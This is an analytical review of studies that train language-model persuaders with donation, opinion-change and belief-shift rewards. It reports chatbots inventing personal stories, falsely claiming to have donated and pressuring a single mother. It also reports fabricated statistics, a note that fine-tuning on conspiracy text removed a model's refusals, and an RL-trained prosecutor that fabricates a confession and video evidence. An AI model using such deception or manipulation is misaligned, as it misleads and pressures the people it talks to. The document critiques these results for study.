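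## How are dialogue agents trained to raise donations?

The donations in PersuasionForGood show how people responded to other people, but to reward a chatbot for donations, a designer needs to know how people would respond to the chatbot's replies. Researchers have dealt with this missing information by leaving donations out of the reward, having a language model generate the rest of a conversation, or simulating the donor.

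### Rewarding good replies instead of donations

Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Refine and Imitate*, left donations out. They started with a chatbot, built on the language model GPT-2, that already imitated the corpus's human persuaders. At each turn of a human conversation, the chatbot wrote ten candidate replies. The training program scored these along with the reply that the human persuader had actually written:

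| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| The human persuader's own reply | 10 |
| A new reply that uses a persuasion strategy | 3 |
| A new reply that uses none | 2 |
| A reply that repeats or contradicts something said earlier | −2 |

Sentences longer than 50 tokens lost three points. The conversation then continued with the same human reply whatever the chatbot had written, so no listener reacted to the chatbot during training. This is RL without an outcome reward, so a reply that would have lost the donation could still earn three points.

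To find contradictions, the program kept a short profile of each speaker, with facts such as whether they had children or wanted to donate. If the listener had refused to donate, a candidate reply that thanked them for their gift would count as inconsistent. The program compared the chatbot's statements only with earlier parts of the conversation, so a chatbot that claimed to have a daughter would pass as long as it didn't later deny having children.

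The bonus for strategies has a similar gap, because it rewards personal stories even when they are invented. In one conversation, the trained chatbot writes "I have a daughter myself" and adds that it knows what it's like to go to bed hungry. Shi and colleagues highlight a personal story among the strategies in this conversation. Their scoring gives three points to an invented personal story and two to a plain, true reply. The listener had already offered $1 before the chatbot mentioned a daughter, so the claim did not prompt that offer.

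Shi and colleagues also trained a selector to choose which candidate the listener sees. One expert held ten conversations with the chatbot and marked every acceptable candidate at each turn, which took three hours and produced 1,077 labelled replies. The selector learned to imitate these choices. At first, they also used the selector's output as the RL reward, but the selector was wrong about a fifth of the time and favoured common sentences. The chatbot learned to produce common sentences all the time, so they stopped using the selector's output as the reward.

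They then tested the chatbot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 50 people per version. Each person could give up to $2 of their pay and entered the amount privately after the chat. The filter in the table removes repetitive and contradictory replies before the selector picks a reply.

| Version | Average gift | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|
| Starting chatbot | $0.33 | 50% |
| With filter | $0.38 | 57% |
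| With filter and selector | $0.62 | 72% |
| With filter, selector and RL | $0.53 | 61% |

The full system raised significantly more than the starting chatbot, but the version without RL raised the most. With only 50 people in each group, the difference between 72% without RL and 61% with it could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that RL reduced donations, and it gives no sign that RL increased them. Listeners gave the RL version less money but rated it slightly more persuasive, at 2.98 out of 5 compared with 2.72. Most of the improvement over the starting chatbot seems to come from three hours of one expert's judgement.

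### Rewriting conversations in hindsight

In *How to Ask for Donations* (Tran, Alikhani and Litman, 2022), the persuader learned user-specific policies online, from conversations it took part in during training.

Hong and colleagues avoided the need for live partners with offline RL, which trains on a fixed collection of finished conversations. The drawback is that the agent can only learn strategies that appear somewhere in the collection, and people often fail to persuade a reluctant donor. Hong and colleagues therefore produced better examples by rewriting the conversations they had:

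1. GPT-3.5 reads a finished conversation and names three places where the charity worker could have been more persuasive, with a new line for each.
2. The program picks one of the three at random, cuts the conversation there and inserts the new line.
3. A copy of GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 100 conversations from the corpus, writes the rest of the conversation for both sides.
4. GPT-3.5 reads the result and labels how much the donor gave, from $0 to $2. The program discards conversations that end without a decision.
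5. A smaller model, LLaMA-7B, trains on the original and rewritten conversations together, five times as many as in the original set.

They reason that a language model can identify a mistake more easily when given the listener's reaction. But the donor's reaction to the new line is also written by a language model. Hong and colleagues found that ordinary language models simulated donors who were too agreeable, so they fine-tuned one on human conversations. They trained another on only the quarter of conversations that had raised the least, and sometimes used it to simulate donors who were harder to persuade.

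In one of their examples, the rewriting added a person who appears nowhere in the printed conversation. The human persuader had said that many children live in war zones, in places like Syria. GPT-3.5 suggested telling the donor about Ahmad, a boy in Syria who can now safely attend school thanks to donors. It also advised the worker to build "a sense of urgency", but the line it then wrote was a mild offer to help with the donation right away, with a note that it only takes a minute.

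When Hong and colleagues used the same method to train a mental health counsellor, GPT-3.5 gave the opposite advice. It criticised a supporter for creating a sense of urgency and recommended stressing that the person could choose when to seek help. The instruction to persuade had tilted the examples towards urgency before any reward was applied.

The reward can then reinforce whatever the rewriting adds. In another rewritten line, the worker says that $1 can provide a meal for a child. The imagined donor agrees to give, and GPT-3.5 labels the conversation with a donation of $1, but no step checks whether the claim about the meal is true.

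### Fifteen people and a sceptic

Hong and colleagues asked 15 people to talk to each agent three times. Each conversation could run to ten messages from each side, and participants kept whatever they did not donate. The researchers mention nine conversations per person, which is enough for three agents, but they report results for six. Each agent therefore had at most 45 conversations with people, and possibly only about half that many.

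| Agent | How it works | Average gift, people | Average gift, simulated donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight RL | RL on original and rewritten conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 |
| Zero-shot RL | RL on conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| ProCoT | GPT-3.5, prompted to reason about strategies | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| GDP-Zero | GPT-3.5, prompted to search over strategies | $0.42 | $0.35 |
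| Rejection fine-tuning | Imitates the best quarter after rewriting | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates the best quarter of the human conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 |

With real people, the hindsight agent's lead over the next best agent was five cents. Individual gifts varied too much for a test of this size to distinguish that lead from zero. In simulation, its lead was 21 cents and statistically significant. Hong and colleagues attribute the larger lead to the simulated donors, half of whom they had made unfriendly or skeptical.

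Another possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 wrote or rewrote much of the material that the two RL agents learned from, and also played the simulated donors. The RL agents may have learned partly what GPT-3.5 responds to. This would help explain why ProCoT nearly matched them in conversations with people but fell far behind in simulation.

The sample conversations with skeptical listeners show a clearer difference. The zero-shot RL agent tells one listener about Maria, a little girl whose community has no safe space for children because of conflict. The listener replies that the story is sad but they are skeptical of charities in general. The agent agrees that it's heartbreaking and goes on describing the charity's support for children. The agent trained by rejection fine-tuning does much the same. When its listener worries that the money will be wasted, it vouches for the charity's reputation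 and starts another heartwarming story.

The hindsight agent responds to the doubt directly. It concedes that some charities spend money unwisely, and in another conversation it tells a worried listener that about 87% of every dollar goes to programmes for children. If these replies are typical, training on a donation reward moved the agent away from emotional appeals that weren't working and towards relevant information.

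Some of the information the agents gave appears to be false. Two of the weaker agents tell stories about a girl named Maria, who in one story lacks a safe place because of conflict and in the other has just gone to school for the first time thanks to the charity. The shared name suggests that the language models made both girls up. The hindsight agent tells its sceptic that the charity helped "more than 155 children worldwide" last year, an implausibly small number for an international organisation. Hong and colleagues mention that adding a fact-retrieval system could prevent such errors, but they did not add one.

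### Choosing among 27 strategies

The agents described so far choose their own words. A group at KDDI Research in Japan instead trains the persuader to choose a strategy, such as a logical appeal, and another component writes the message.

The group's earlier systems reworked the corpus by estimating what a listener would have said if the persuader had used a different strategy. *Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome* (2024) left for future work whether the resulting dialogues, once put into words, would lead to a donation. For the 2025 system, Zeng and colleagues used a model to predict that their improved conversations would raise $508.78, compared with the $477.62 people actually gave. The predicted gain is about three cents per conversation.

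The latest version, *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026), adds a simulated listener. The open-weight model Mistral-7B played a donor responding to the persuader in 1,000 generated conversations. At each turn, the persuader estimates the listener's personality, chooses one of 27 strategies and retrieves a suitable sentence that a human persuader wrote in PersuasionForGood. If nothing in the corpus fits well enough, a language model writes the reply. When the listener asks a direct question about the charity, the system skips the choice of strategy and uses a prepared answer.

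The personality estimate consists of 81 numbers. Of these, 25 correspond to numerical scores in the corpus, and the other 56 represent seven traits recorded as categories, with eight numbers for each trait. A small neural network learns to predict all 81 from the most recent exchange and updates its estimate as the conversation continues. For human participants, the researchers compared these predictions with questionnaire answers and found detectable but incomplete agreement. Mistral has no such answers, so the simulation has no true personality to compare with the estimate.

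To choose a strategy, the persuader estimates a Q-value for each one, which is the total reward it can expect if it uses that strategy now and chooses well afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

target = reward this turn + 0.99 × estimated value of the best strategy next turn

Suppose that praising the listener earns a reward of 0.1 now, and the best strategy on the next turn has an estimated value of 0.6. The target value for praise is then 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.69. If the agent had valued praise at 0.5, training raises that estimate toward 0.69, even though the praise itself earned only 0.1. The agent can therefore learn to build rapport before asking for money.

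The method, called D3QN, has two refinements. First, one network chooses the next strategy and a separate, slower-changing copy estimates its value, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Second, the system splits each Q-value into the value of the situation and the advantage of the strategy over the average strategy. This helps the agent separate the effect of its own choices from that of a generous listener, who makes every strategy look good.

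### The composite donation reward

Zeng and colleagues combine three signals:

reward = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

Agreement measures whether the listener says they will donate, and donation measures the amount, capped at $2. The printed formula uses the same name for the agreement and change-of-mind terms, but the accompanying text makes clear that the first is meant to be agreement. Read literally, the formula would give a bonus of 0.2 for every change of mind.

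Zeng and colleagues introduced the penalty to discourage listeners from taking back a promise, though a listener may have good reasons to do so. Their count of changed minds in the corpus covers both directions, so it includes people who refused during the chat and then gave money. A simplified example shows how the weights work. Suppose that agreement and change of mind each count as 0 or 1, that the donation counts in dollars, and that the agent receives one score for the whole conversation:

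| What the listener does | Agreement | Donation | Change of mind | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees and gives $1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Agrees and gives nothing | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| Refuses and gives nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Refuses, then gives $1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| Refuses, then gives $0.30 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.2 | −0.08 |

An agent gets a higher reward when a listener promises to donate and doesn't than when the listener refuses and gives nothing, because the credit for agreement is twice the penalty for a broken promise. An agent could therefore gain by pressing a reluctant listener to say yes, even if the listener never pays. The penalty would have to exceed 0.4 to reverse this. An agent also gets a lower reward when its listener refuses but then voluntarily gives 30 cents than when its listener gives nothing.

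In practice, the agent doesn't receive these exact scores. Three reward models predict them from the text of the conversation. Zeng and colleagues tested the predictors on conversations held out from training and measured R², the share of the variation in the real outcomes that the predictions explain:

| Predictor | Weight in the reward | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.4 | 0.015 |
| Donation | 0.4 | 0.155 |
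| Change of mind | −0.2 | 0.063 |

The agreement predictor was not significantly better than chance, but it has the same weight as the donation predictor. An agent trained on its output learns which conversations get high predictions, and those predictions are almost unrelated to whether people agree.

The evaluation has the same weakness, because it relied on predicted rewards and involved no human participants. Zeng and colleagues ran 240 simulated conversations for each version of the agent and added up the predicted rewards. Versions with the personality estimate generally scored higher. Versions with the change-of-mind term had fewer predicted changes of mind and slightly higher predicted donations, but the agent with that term had been trained to reduce predicted changes of mind. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the predictors may have affected what the agent learned.

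Their sample conversation shows that the simulated listener can go wrong too. When the persuader asks how much the listener would like to give, Mistral, which is supposed to be the donor, slips into the fundraiser's role. It asks whether $2 would "feel comfortable for you today" and says the money could feed five children for a month. The system labels this message as the listener naming a donation, and the persuader replies that this is great.

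### What did the researchers check about tactics?

*DialogXpert* (2025), another RL system for the same task, chooses a strategy from a menu and turns it into an instruction for a language model. The instructions include asking why the listener is hesitant, sharing factual information about how donations help, and suggesting that a willing listener give a bit more. None of these is an instruction to deceive, but the language model can still write something false while following them.

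Zeng and colleagues' retrieval method has a similar problem because it can reuse a human persuader's promise to donate, which a program cannot keep. It can also praise the listener. In the sample conversation, the persuader expresses relief that people like the listener still care, just before the listener agrees to give.

Limits on pressure that apply during training can also be absent when the agent is used. Zeng and colleagues capped donation requests at three when their system generated training conversations. They describe this cap only for data generation, and say that the trained agent chooses strategies by Q-value.

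Zeng and colleagues write that their system avoids manipulation because it infers personality from the conversation instead of using fixed stereotypes. They did not test this, and the argument is weak. A persuader can use a more accurate picture of the listener to give relevant information, but also to identify who is most likely to give in to guilt.

The other evaluations did not measure manipulation either. Shi and colleagues asked listeners to rate repetition, consistency, fluency, persuasiveness and the overall experience. Hong and colleagues asked how natural and relevant the replies were. Participants in Shi and colleagues' study learned only at the end of the conversation that they had been talking to a chatbot, so a good rating for consistency does not show whether they would have objected to the chatbot's invented daughter.

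Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a statement in one of their sample conversations was inaccurate, and they call for more fact-checking. In another conversation, the listener asks whether the chatbot has donated. It falsely answers that it has given $1, which probably affects the listener's decision to "do $1 too". In a third, a single mother says that she would need more convincing to take money from her toddler for other people's children. The chatbot replies that helping a child is more important than helping yourself. She eventually gives 50 cents because, she says, the chatbot is so consistent.

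Neither chatbot was trained with RL. They learned from human persuaders, and the selector or filter didn't block these lines. The examples show that imitation alone can produce false personal claims and pressure, but not whether a donation reward makes these tactics more common.

Researchers would have to count such claims before and after training to find out, but Shi, Hong and Zeng and their colleagues report no such count. That they report no manipulation is weak evidence that there was none, especially since the printed conversations contain examples. Even a careful count would need more conversations than most of these tests had. If researchers checked 50 conversations and found no false claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

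## How is a change of opinion turned into a reward?

A donation amount can serve directly as a reward, but measuring a change of opinion requires asking the listener for their opinion twice, before and after the conversation. The simplest scheme bases the reward on how many points the opinion moved. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), researchers promised human persuaders $1 for every 20 percentage points they moved another participant's opinion in the assigned direction, up to $5 for moving it from one end of the scale to the other.

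Hackenburg and colleagues built a stance-change reward for language models in a study published in *Science* in December 2025. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, and the persuasive conversations covered 707 political positions. Before and after the chat, each person rated from 0 to 100 how far they supported a policy, thought it was a bad idea and thought it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" rating when scoring. Persuasive chats lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers prompted the model not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

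Researchers measured persuasion by comparing people's final opinions with those of a control group, who had mostly chatted with an AI about something harmless, such as cats or dogs. Ratings drift when people are asked twice, even if nobody argues with them, and comparing against the control group removes this drift from the average. A reward for a single conversation can't be corrected this way, because nobody can observe how the same person would have answered after a harmless chat.

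As a partial substitute, Hackenburg and colleagues selected conversations for imitation training by comparing each person's final rating with a prediction. A statistical model made the prediction from the person's first rating, the issue and their background. The researchers kept the quarter of conversations in which the final rating exceeded the prediction by the most. Suppose one listener moves from 50 to 62 when the model predicted 58, and another moves from 90 to 96 when it predicted 91. The first shift is twice as large, but the second conversation ranks higher because the final rating exceeded the prediction by five points instead of four.

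A rating taken straight after a conversation may also partly reflect politeness towards the other party. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. A reward calculated at the end of the chat counts opinion change that fades as much as change that lasts.

### Scoring a reply before anyone reads it

The reward model had to score replies in the middle of a conversation, but the listener's final opinion was known only at the end. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore split each training conversation into its first turn, its first two turns, and so on, and trained GPT-4o to predict from each part how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To keep the model from memorising its training data, they also trained it to predict the listener's next message, whether the listener had given the latest reply a thumbs up, and how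 the listener would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy.

A dull opening gets part of the credit for a strong finish, as the greeting did in the GRPO example, and the reward model has no data on the effect of any single reply by itself.

For best-of-N selection, Hackenburg and colleagues drew 12 candidate replies per turn in the second study and 20 in the third. This increased the persuasive effect of two open-weight Llama models by 2.32 points, almost a third of the 7.3-point baseline. The smaller model, with eight billion parameters, rose from roughly 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The share of the two models' claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points.

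Imitation training, which had added almost nothing to persuasion, raised the share of accurate claims on the same two models by 4.89 points.

Selection helped much less with the most capable commercial models of the time, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. It made no difference in the second study (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63 on a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. They also think their method understates what such a reward could do, because all the candidates at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy. The reward model could pick the best story or the best set of facts, but could not switch from stories to facts.

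Other kinds of training mattered more than the computing power used in a model's initial training. The newer of two GPT-4o versions, released about seven months apart, was 3.50 points more persuasive, whereas the researchers estimate that multiplying that computing power by ten adds only 1.59 points. The share of the newer version's claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so this comparison can't show that a persuasion reward caused either difference.

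### Information persuades, even when some of it is wrong

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned each persuasive conversation one of eight prompts. In some, they told the model to use a particular technique, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. In the basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective prompt was to give facts, evidence and expert opinion that the listener was unlikely to know. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic prompt, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added only 0.43 points.

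The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims also produced larger shifts in opinion, with a correlation of 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation is based on only eight prompts, and its 95% interval is 0.09 to 0.99. Listeners' reports of how much they had learned showed the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on how the researchers counted claims.

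"Information" here means checkable claims, true or false. A search-enabled version of GPT-4o rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

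Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. By these figures, a listener would hear about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, and more than three times as many accurate claims.

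The reward model raised the Llama models' output by 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. Unless those claims were unusually effective, the reward model must also have rewarded some other feature of the replies, perhaps better-chosen facts or a more confident tone.

### Is inaccuracy a cause or a by-product?

These results fit two explanations. False claims might persuade better than true ones, so a stance-change reward would directly favour lying. Or persuasive models might make more claims of every kind and get more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second, based on two pieces of evidence.

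First, they told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. The accurate share of its claims fell by 2.51 points. Persuasion also fell, by 0.73 points, but the difference was not significant (95% interval −1.74 to +0.28). If the instruction to fabricate increased persuasion at all, it probably did so by less than a third of a point.

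This is a weak test of whether lies persuade. About a quarter of the model's claims were already inaccurate under the ordinary prompt, and telling it to fabricate made only about one more claim in 40 inaccurate. Even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, such a small increase would barely change the average persuasive effect.

The second piece of evidence covers all the experimental conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasion varied with the number of inaccurate claims while holding the total number of claims fixed. In no study did more inaccurate claims go with more persuasion. Their coefficients also show roughly what an extra claim of each kind was worth. An extra accurate claim raises only the total, whereas an extra inaccurate one raises both the total and the inaccurate count, so its value is the sum of the two coefficients:

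| Conversations | Extra accurate claim | Extra inaccurate claim |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first chat | +1.21 points | 1.21 − 3.45 = −2.24 |
| Study 1, second chat | +0.43 | 0.43 − 0.20 = +0.23 |
| Study 2 | +0.49 | 0.49 − 0.35 = +0.14 |
| Study 3 | +0.31 | 0.31 − 0.30 = +0.01 |

The first row is probably misleading because that chat included some very small models that were both inaccurate and poor at arguing. In the third study, which used only strong models, an extra false claim added almost nothing to persuasion. These are associations between averages, and the estimates for the second chat and the second study are too uncertain to tell whether false claims added less than true ones.

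In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose researchers led the study, suggests that a model which keeps adding claims may eventually run out of facts it knows reliably and start producing weaker material. The reward model would not stop this, because it scored the text of a reply and could not look anything up, and an invented statistic can look as specific as a real one.

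If inaccuracy is a by-product, a designer might be able to remove false claims without losing much persuasion. But training can still make inaccuracy more common, because adding a false claim raises the reward whenever it persuades better than adding nothing, even if a true claim would have persuaded better still. In Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment, RL against a simulated juror produced fabrication.

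### Training on pairs of arguments

A designer can also turn opinion change into a reward without a separate reward model, by comparing pairs of arguments. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, started from a public dataset in which people had rated a claim before and after reading an argument for it. They paired arguments for the same claim whose effects differed by more than two points, and labelled the one with the larger effect the winner and the other the loser, without recording the size of the difference. Preference optimisation then trained the model to make the winning argument more likely relative to the losing one.

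Researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages. The original model refused some requests to be persuasive, so the first stage trained it on text from conspiracy websites, which overrode the refusals. The second stage was supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments, and the third was preference optimisation on preference pairs. Then 835 Americans each read texts on ten political issues from one of these versions, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source.

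| Texts from | Average change of opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral source | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, then preference optimisation | 0.185 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced a clear gain (0.076), and preference optimisation added no detectable improvement. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove preference optimisation has no effect. Based on their printed averages, the 95% interval for its effect runs from about −0.05 to +0.06, so it could have added a gain about 80% as large as the one from fine-tuning.

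The pattern seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, who got their gain from the reward model and none from imitation, but the two studies differ too much to compare directly. Dalmiere and colleagues drew the pairs from the same arguments that the model had just learned to imitate, so the model had little new to learn in the third stage. Their participants read fixed texts, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues could use their reward model to choose a reply to what the listener had just written. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not preregister their study or test persuasive fine-tuning without the conspiracy stage before it.

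### Bayesian persuasion

Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, is an economic theory of how much an honest persuader can influence a rational listener. The persuader chooses what information to reveal, and the listener knows how the persuader makes that choice.

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 20% chance that a charity's programme works, and will give only if that chance reaches 50%. With no further information, the donor never gives. If the charity commissions a perfect evaluation and publishes the result, the donor gives 20% of the time. But the charity can do better with a lenient evaluation, one that passes every programme that works and also a quarter of those that don't. Across 100 such programmes, the results would be:

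| Result | Programmes that work | Programmes that don't | Donor's belief after the result | Donor gives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 20 | 50% | Yes |
| Fail | 0 | 60 | 0% | No |

The donor now gives 40% of the time, twice as often as under full disclosure, although the charity has not lied and the donor knows how lenient the evaluation is. If the evaluation passed one more bad programme, a programme that passed would have a 20 in 41 chance of success, and the donor would stop giving.

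The theory also requires the listener's possible later beliefs to average out to the original one, a limit known as Bayes plausibility. Here, the donor's belief rises to 50% in 40% of cases and falls to 0% in the other 60%, which averages to 20%. The charity gains because giving depends on whether that belief crosses a threshold. If the charity's reward were proportional to the donor's belief, its average gain would be zero, whatever evaluation it chose.

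A stance-change reward is close to that second case, yet models earn positive rewards on average. This may be partly because real listeners don't fully allow for the persuader choosing which evidence to present. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had less reason to allow for this than the donor in the example, since the models had instructions to hide their aim.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You used this theory to design a training environment. A simulated listener chooses one of seven positions on a debating claim, from strongly oppose (1) to strongly support (7), and the persuader's reward is the increase from the listener's initial position. Cheng and You say that their framework focuses on truthful persuasion, but the persuader makes no binding commitment like the charity's choice of evaluation. A language model writing freely could claim that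 all 100 programmes passed, and it would be rewarded unless the listener doubted the claim.

After training on about 2,700 claims, a three-billion-parameter Llama model moved the simulated listener by an average of 0.38 points over three rounds of conversation, up from 0.21 before training. An eight-billion-parameter Llama without this training moved the listener by 0.42 points, and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, by 1.27. With a single message instead of three rounds, the small model barely improved, from −0.01 to 0.03.

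Cheng and You also tried the trained persuader on simulated listeners that it had not met in training:

| Simulated listener | Before training | After training with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral | 1.34 | 1.58 |
| Qwen | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The gains carried over to other listeners, so the persuader had learned more than the quirks of one listener. But changing the listener affected persuasion far more than training the persuader did. Before any training, the same small model was more than six times as persuasive with Mistral as with Llama. To check that simulated listeners behave sensibly, Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations. The reviewers generally found the changes of opinion reasonable, but all of the conversations used Llama, the hardest of the three to persuade, so the check doesn't show whether Mistral's changes were reasonable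 too.

A language model classified the persuaders' messages by type of appeal. Appeals to evidence, credibility and impact were the most common in both small and large models. This agrees with the information-density finding, but the classifier did not check whether the evidence was real.

### Believing is not the same as acting

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* rewards a persuader for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. After each turn, the trainer asks the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal. The belief score is the average probability of "yes" across the three questions minus the average probability of "no", and the persuader's reward is half of each change in that score. If the score goes from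 −0.4 to 0, dips to −0.1 and ends at 0.6, the rewards are 0.2, −0.05 and 0.35. They add up to 0.5, half the total change, so a longer conversation does not by itself increase the total reward.

With this reward alone, a persuader could keep the listener feeling positive without ever asking for a decision. The researchers therefore added a final reward of +3 for full acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 if the listener remains undecided (including when they want more time to think) and −3 for a refusal. None of the three questions asks whether the listener feels pressured, although the simulated listener has instructions to become more resistant when the persuader pushes.

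In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used real petitions to test whether changing people's opinions also gets them to act. They prompted commercial models to persuade British adults to sign petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people.

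The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation an average of £0.08 more from a bonus of between £0.50 and £4.

The versions of the persuader that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither differs significantly from zero, but both are imprecise because there are so few data points. The 95% interval for the second runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight strategies also gained similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship harder to detect. And because the analysis compares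 strategies rather than individual people, those who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

The results for information are more telling. The prompt that asked for facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions in both experiments. In the second, it was the worst of the eight at gaining signatures:

| Strategy | Rise in share signing |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the model free to choose | 23.7 points |
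| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Leading the listener through growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Opinions moved more where listeners said they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. Learning had no such relationship with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). The finding that information is what persuades people therefore holds for their opinions, but these experiments give no sign that it holds for their actions. Facts still raised signing by 16.2 points, but they had no advantage over the other approaches.

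Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this with the difference in politics between persuading opponents and getting supporters to turn out.

Opinion-change and donation rewards can therefore teach a persuader different things. An agent rewarded for changing opinions would do well to focus on unconvinced listeners and give them facts. An agent rewarded for donations could earn more reward from people who already agree, by helping them plan a gift or leading them from a small promise to a larger one. Hackenburg and colleagues only prompted their models and compared the strategies mainly on signatures, so nobody has yet shown that training on the two rewards produces this difference. But a designer who wants donations and trains on opinion change, because opinions are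 easier to collect, may get an agent that changes opinions but raises little money.

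## Does rewarding belief change alone produce manipulation?

Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model slightly lowered the accuracy of what two Llama models told listeners. Wei and colleagues applied much stronger pressure by training the persuader itself with RL. In their courtroom game, the persuader went from inventing about one fact per game to inventing more than six. This is the most direct evidence that a reward for belief change can teach a model to manipulate, though the listener was also a language model.

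### The courtroom game

The game builds on work by Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They divided the Old Bailey's trial records, which cover 1674 to 1913, into separate items of evidence, such as a constable's testimony that he found a sailor's missing clothes under a bed. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 of these trials and kept another 100 for testing.

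The prosecutor is one of two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, and has the full list of evidence. The juror, a larger Qwen model, has the charge and an outline of the case but receives only the evidence that the prosecutor mentions. Each of the prosecutor's arguments is about 500 words long. Whenever the juror gives a probability of guilt, it also gives a verdict and its reasons, and the prosecutor receives this reply before writing again.

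The fixed list of evidence makes fabricated claims easier to count. In an open debate, a fact-checker would have to research every claim, but here an LLM judge can compare the argument with the list. The judge counts a claim as fabricated only if it adds a specific detail, such as a named person, document or date, that appears in neither the evidence nor the case description.

The neutral juror starts at a 50% probability of guilt. The stubborn juror starts at 10% and is told to update reluctantly, discount rhetoric and wait for "compelling, specific, and well-supported proof". Both jurors are told to treat any evidence the prosecutor reveals as true.

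Apart from the formatting bonus, the prosecutor can earn up to 0.9 for persuading the stubborn juror and up to 0.5 for the neutral one. The prompt describes wrongful convictions as harmful to the prosecution, but the reward has no term for them, so the prosecutor earns as much for convincing the juror that an innocent defendant is guilty as for convincing it that a guilty one is.

### What training changed

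After 100 training steps, both models brought the stubborn juror close to certainty on the test cases:

| Prosecutor | Belief shift before training | Belief shift after | Juror's final belief before | Final belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 59% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 | 47% | 96% |

The evidence in these cases was the same before and after training, so the gain came from how the prosecutor presented it and what the prosecutor added. Even before training, the prosecutor invented about one fact per game despite an instruction to be honest, so RL strengthened an existing tendency. The number of different misaligned tactics per game grew by more than 25%, much less than the growth in fabricated claims. Fabrication, misrepresentation and belief coercion increased the most.

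In one test case, two men are accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. The trained Qwen3-4B prosecutor opens mostly with real evidence, including the constable's discovery of the clothes. The juror raises its belief from 10% to 45% and says the case still lacks an eyewitness or a confession. In the next round, the prosecutor invents the kind of proof the juror said was missing, citing a handwritten confession and a "surveillance video" from a public house, although the trial took place no later than 1913.

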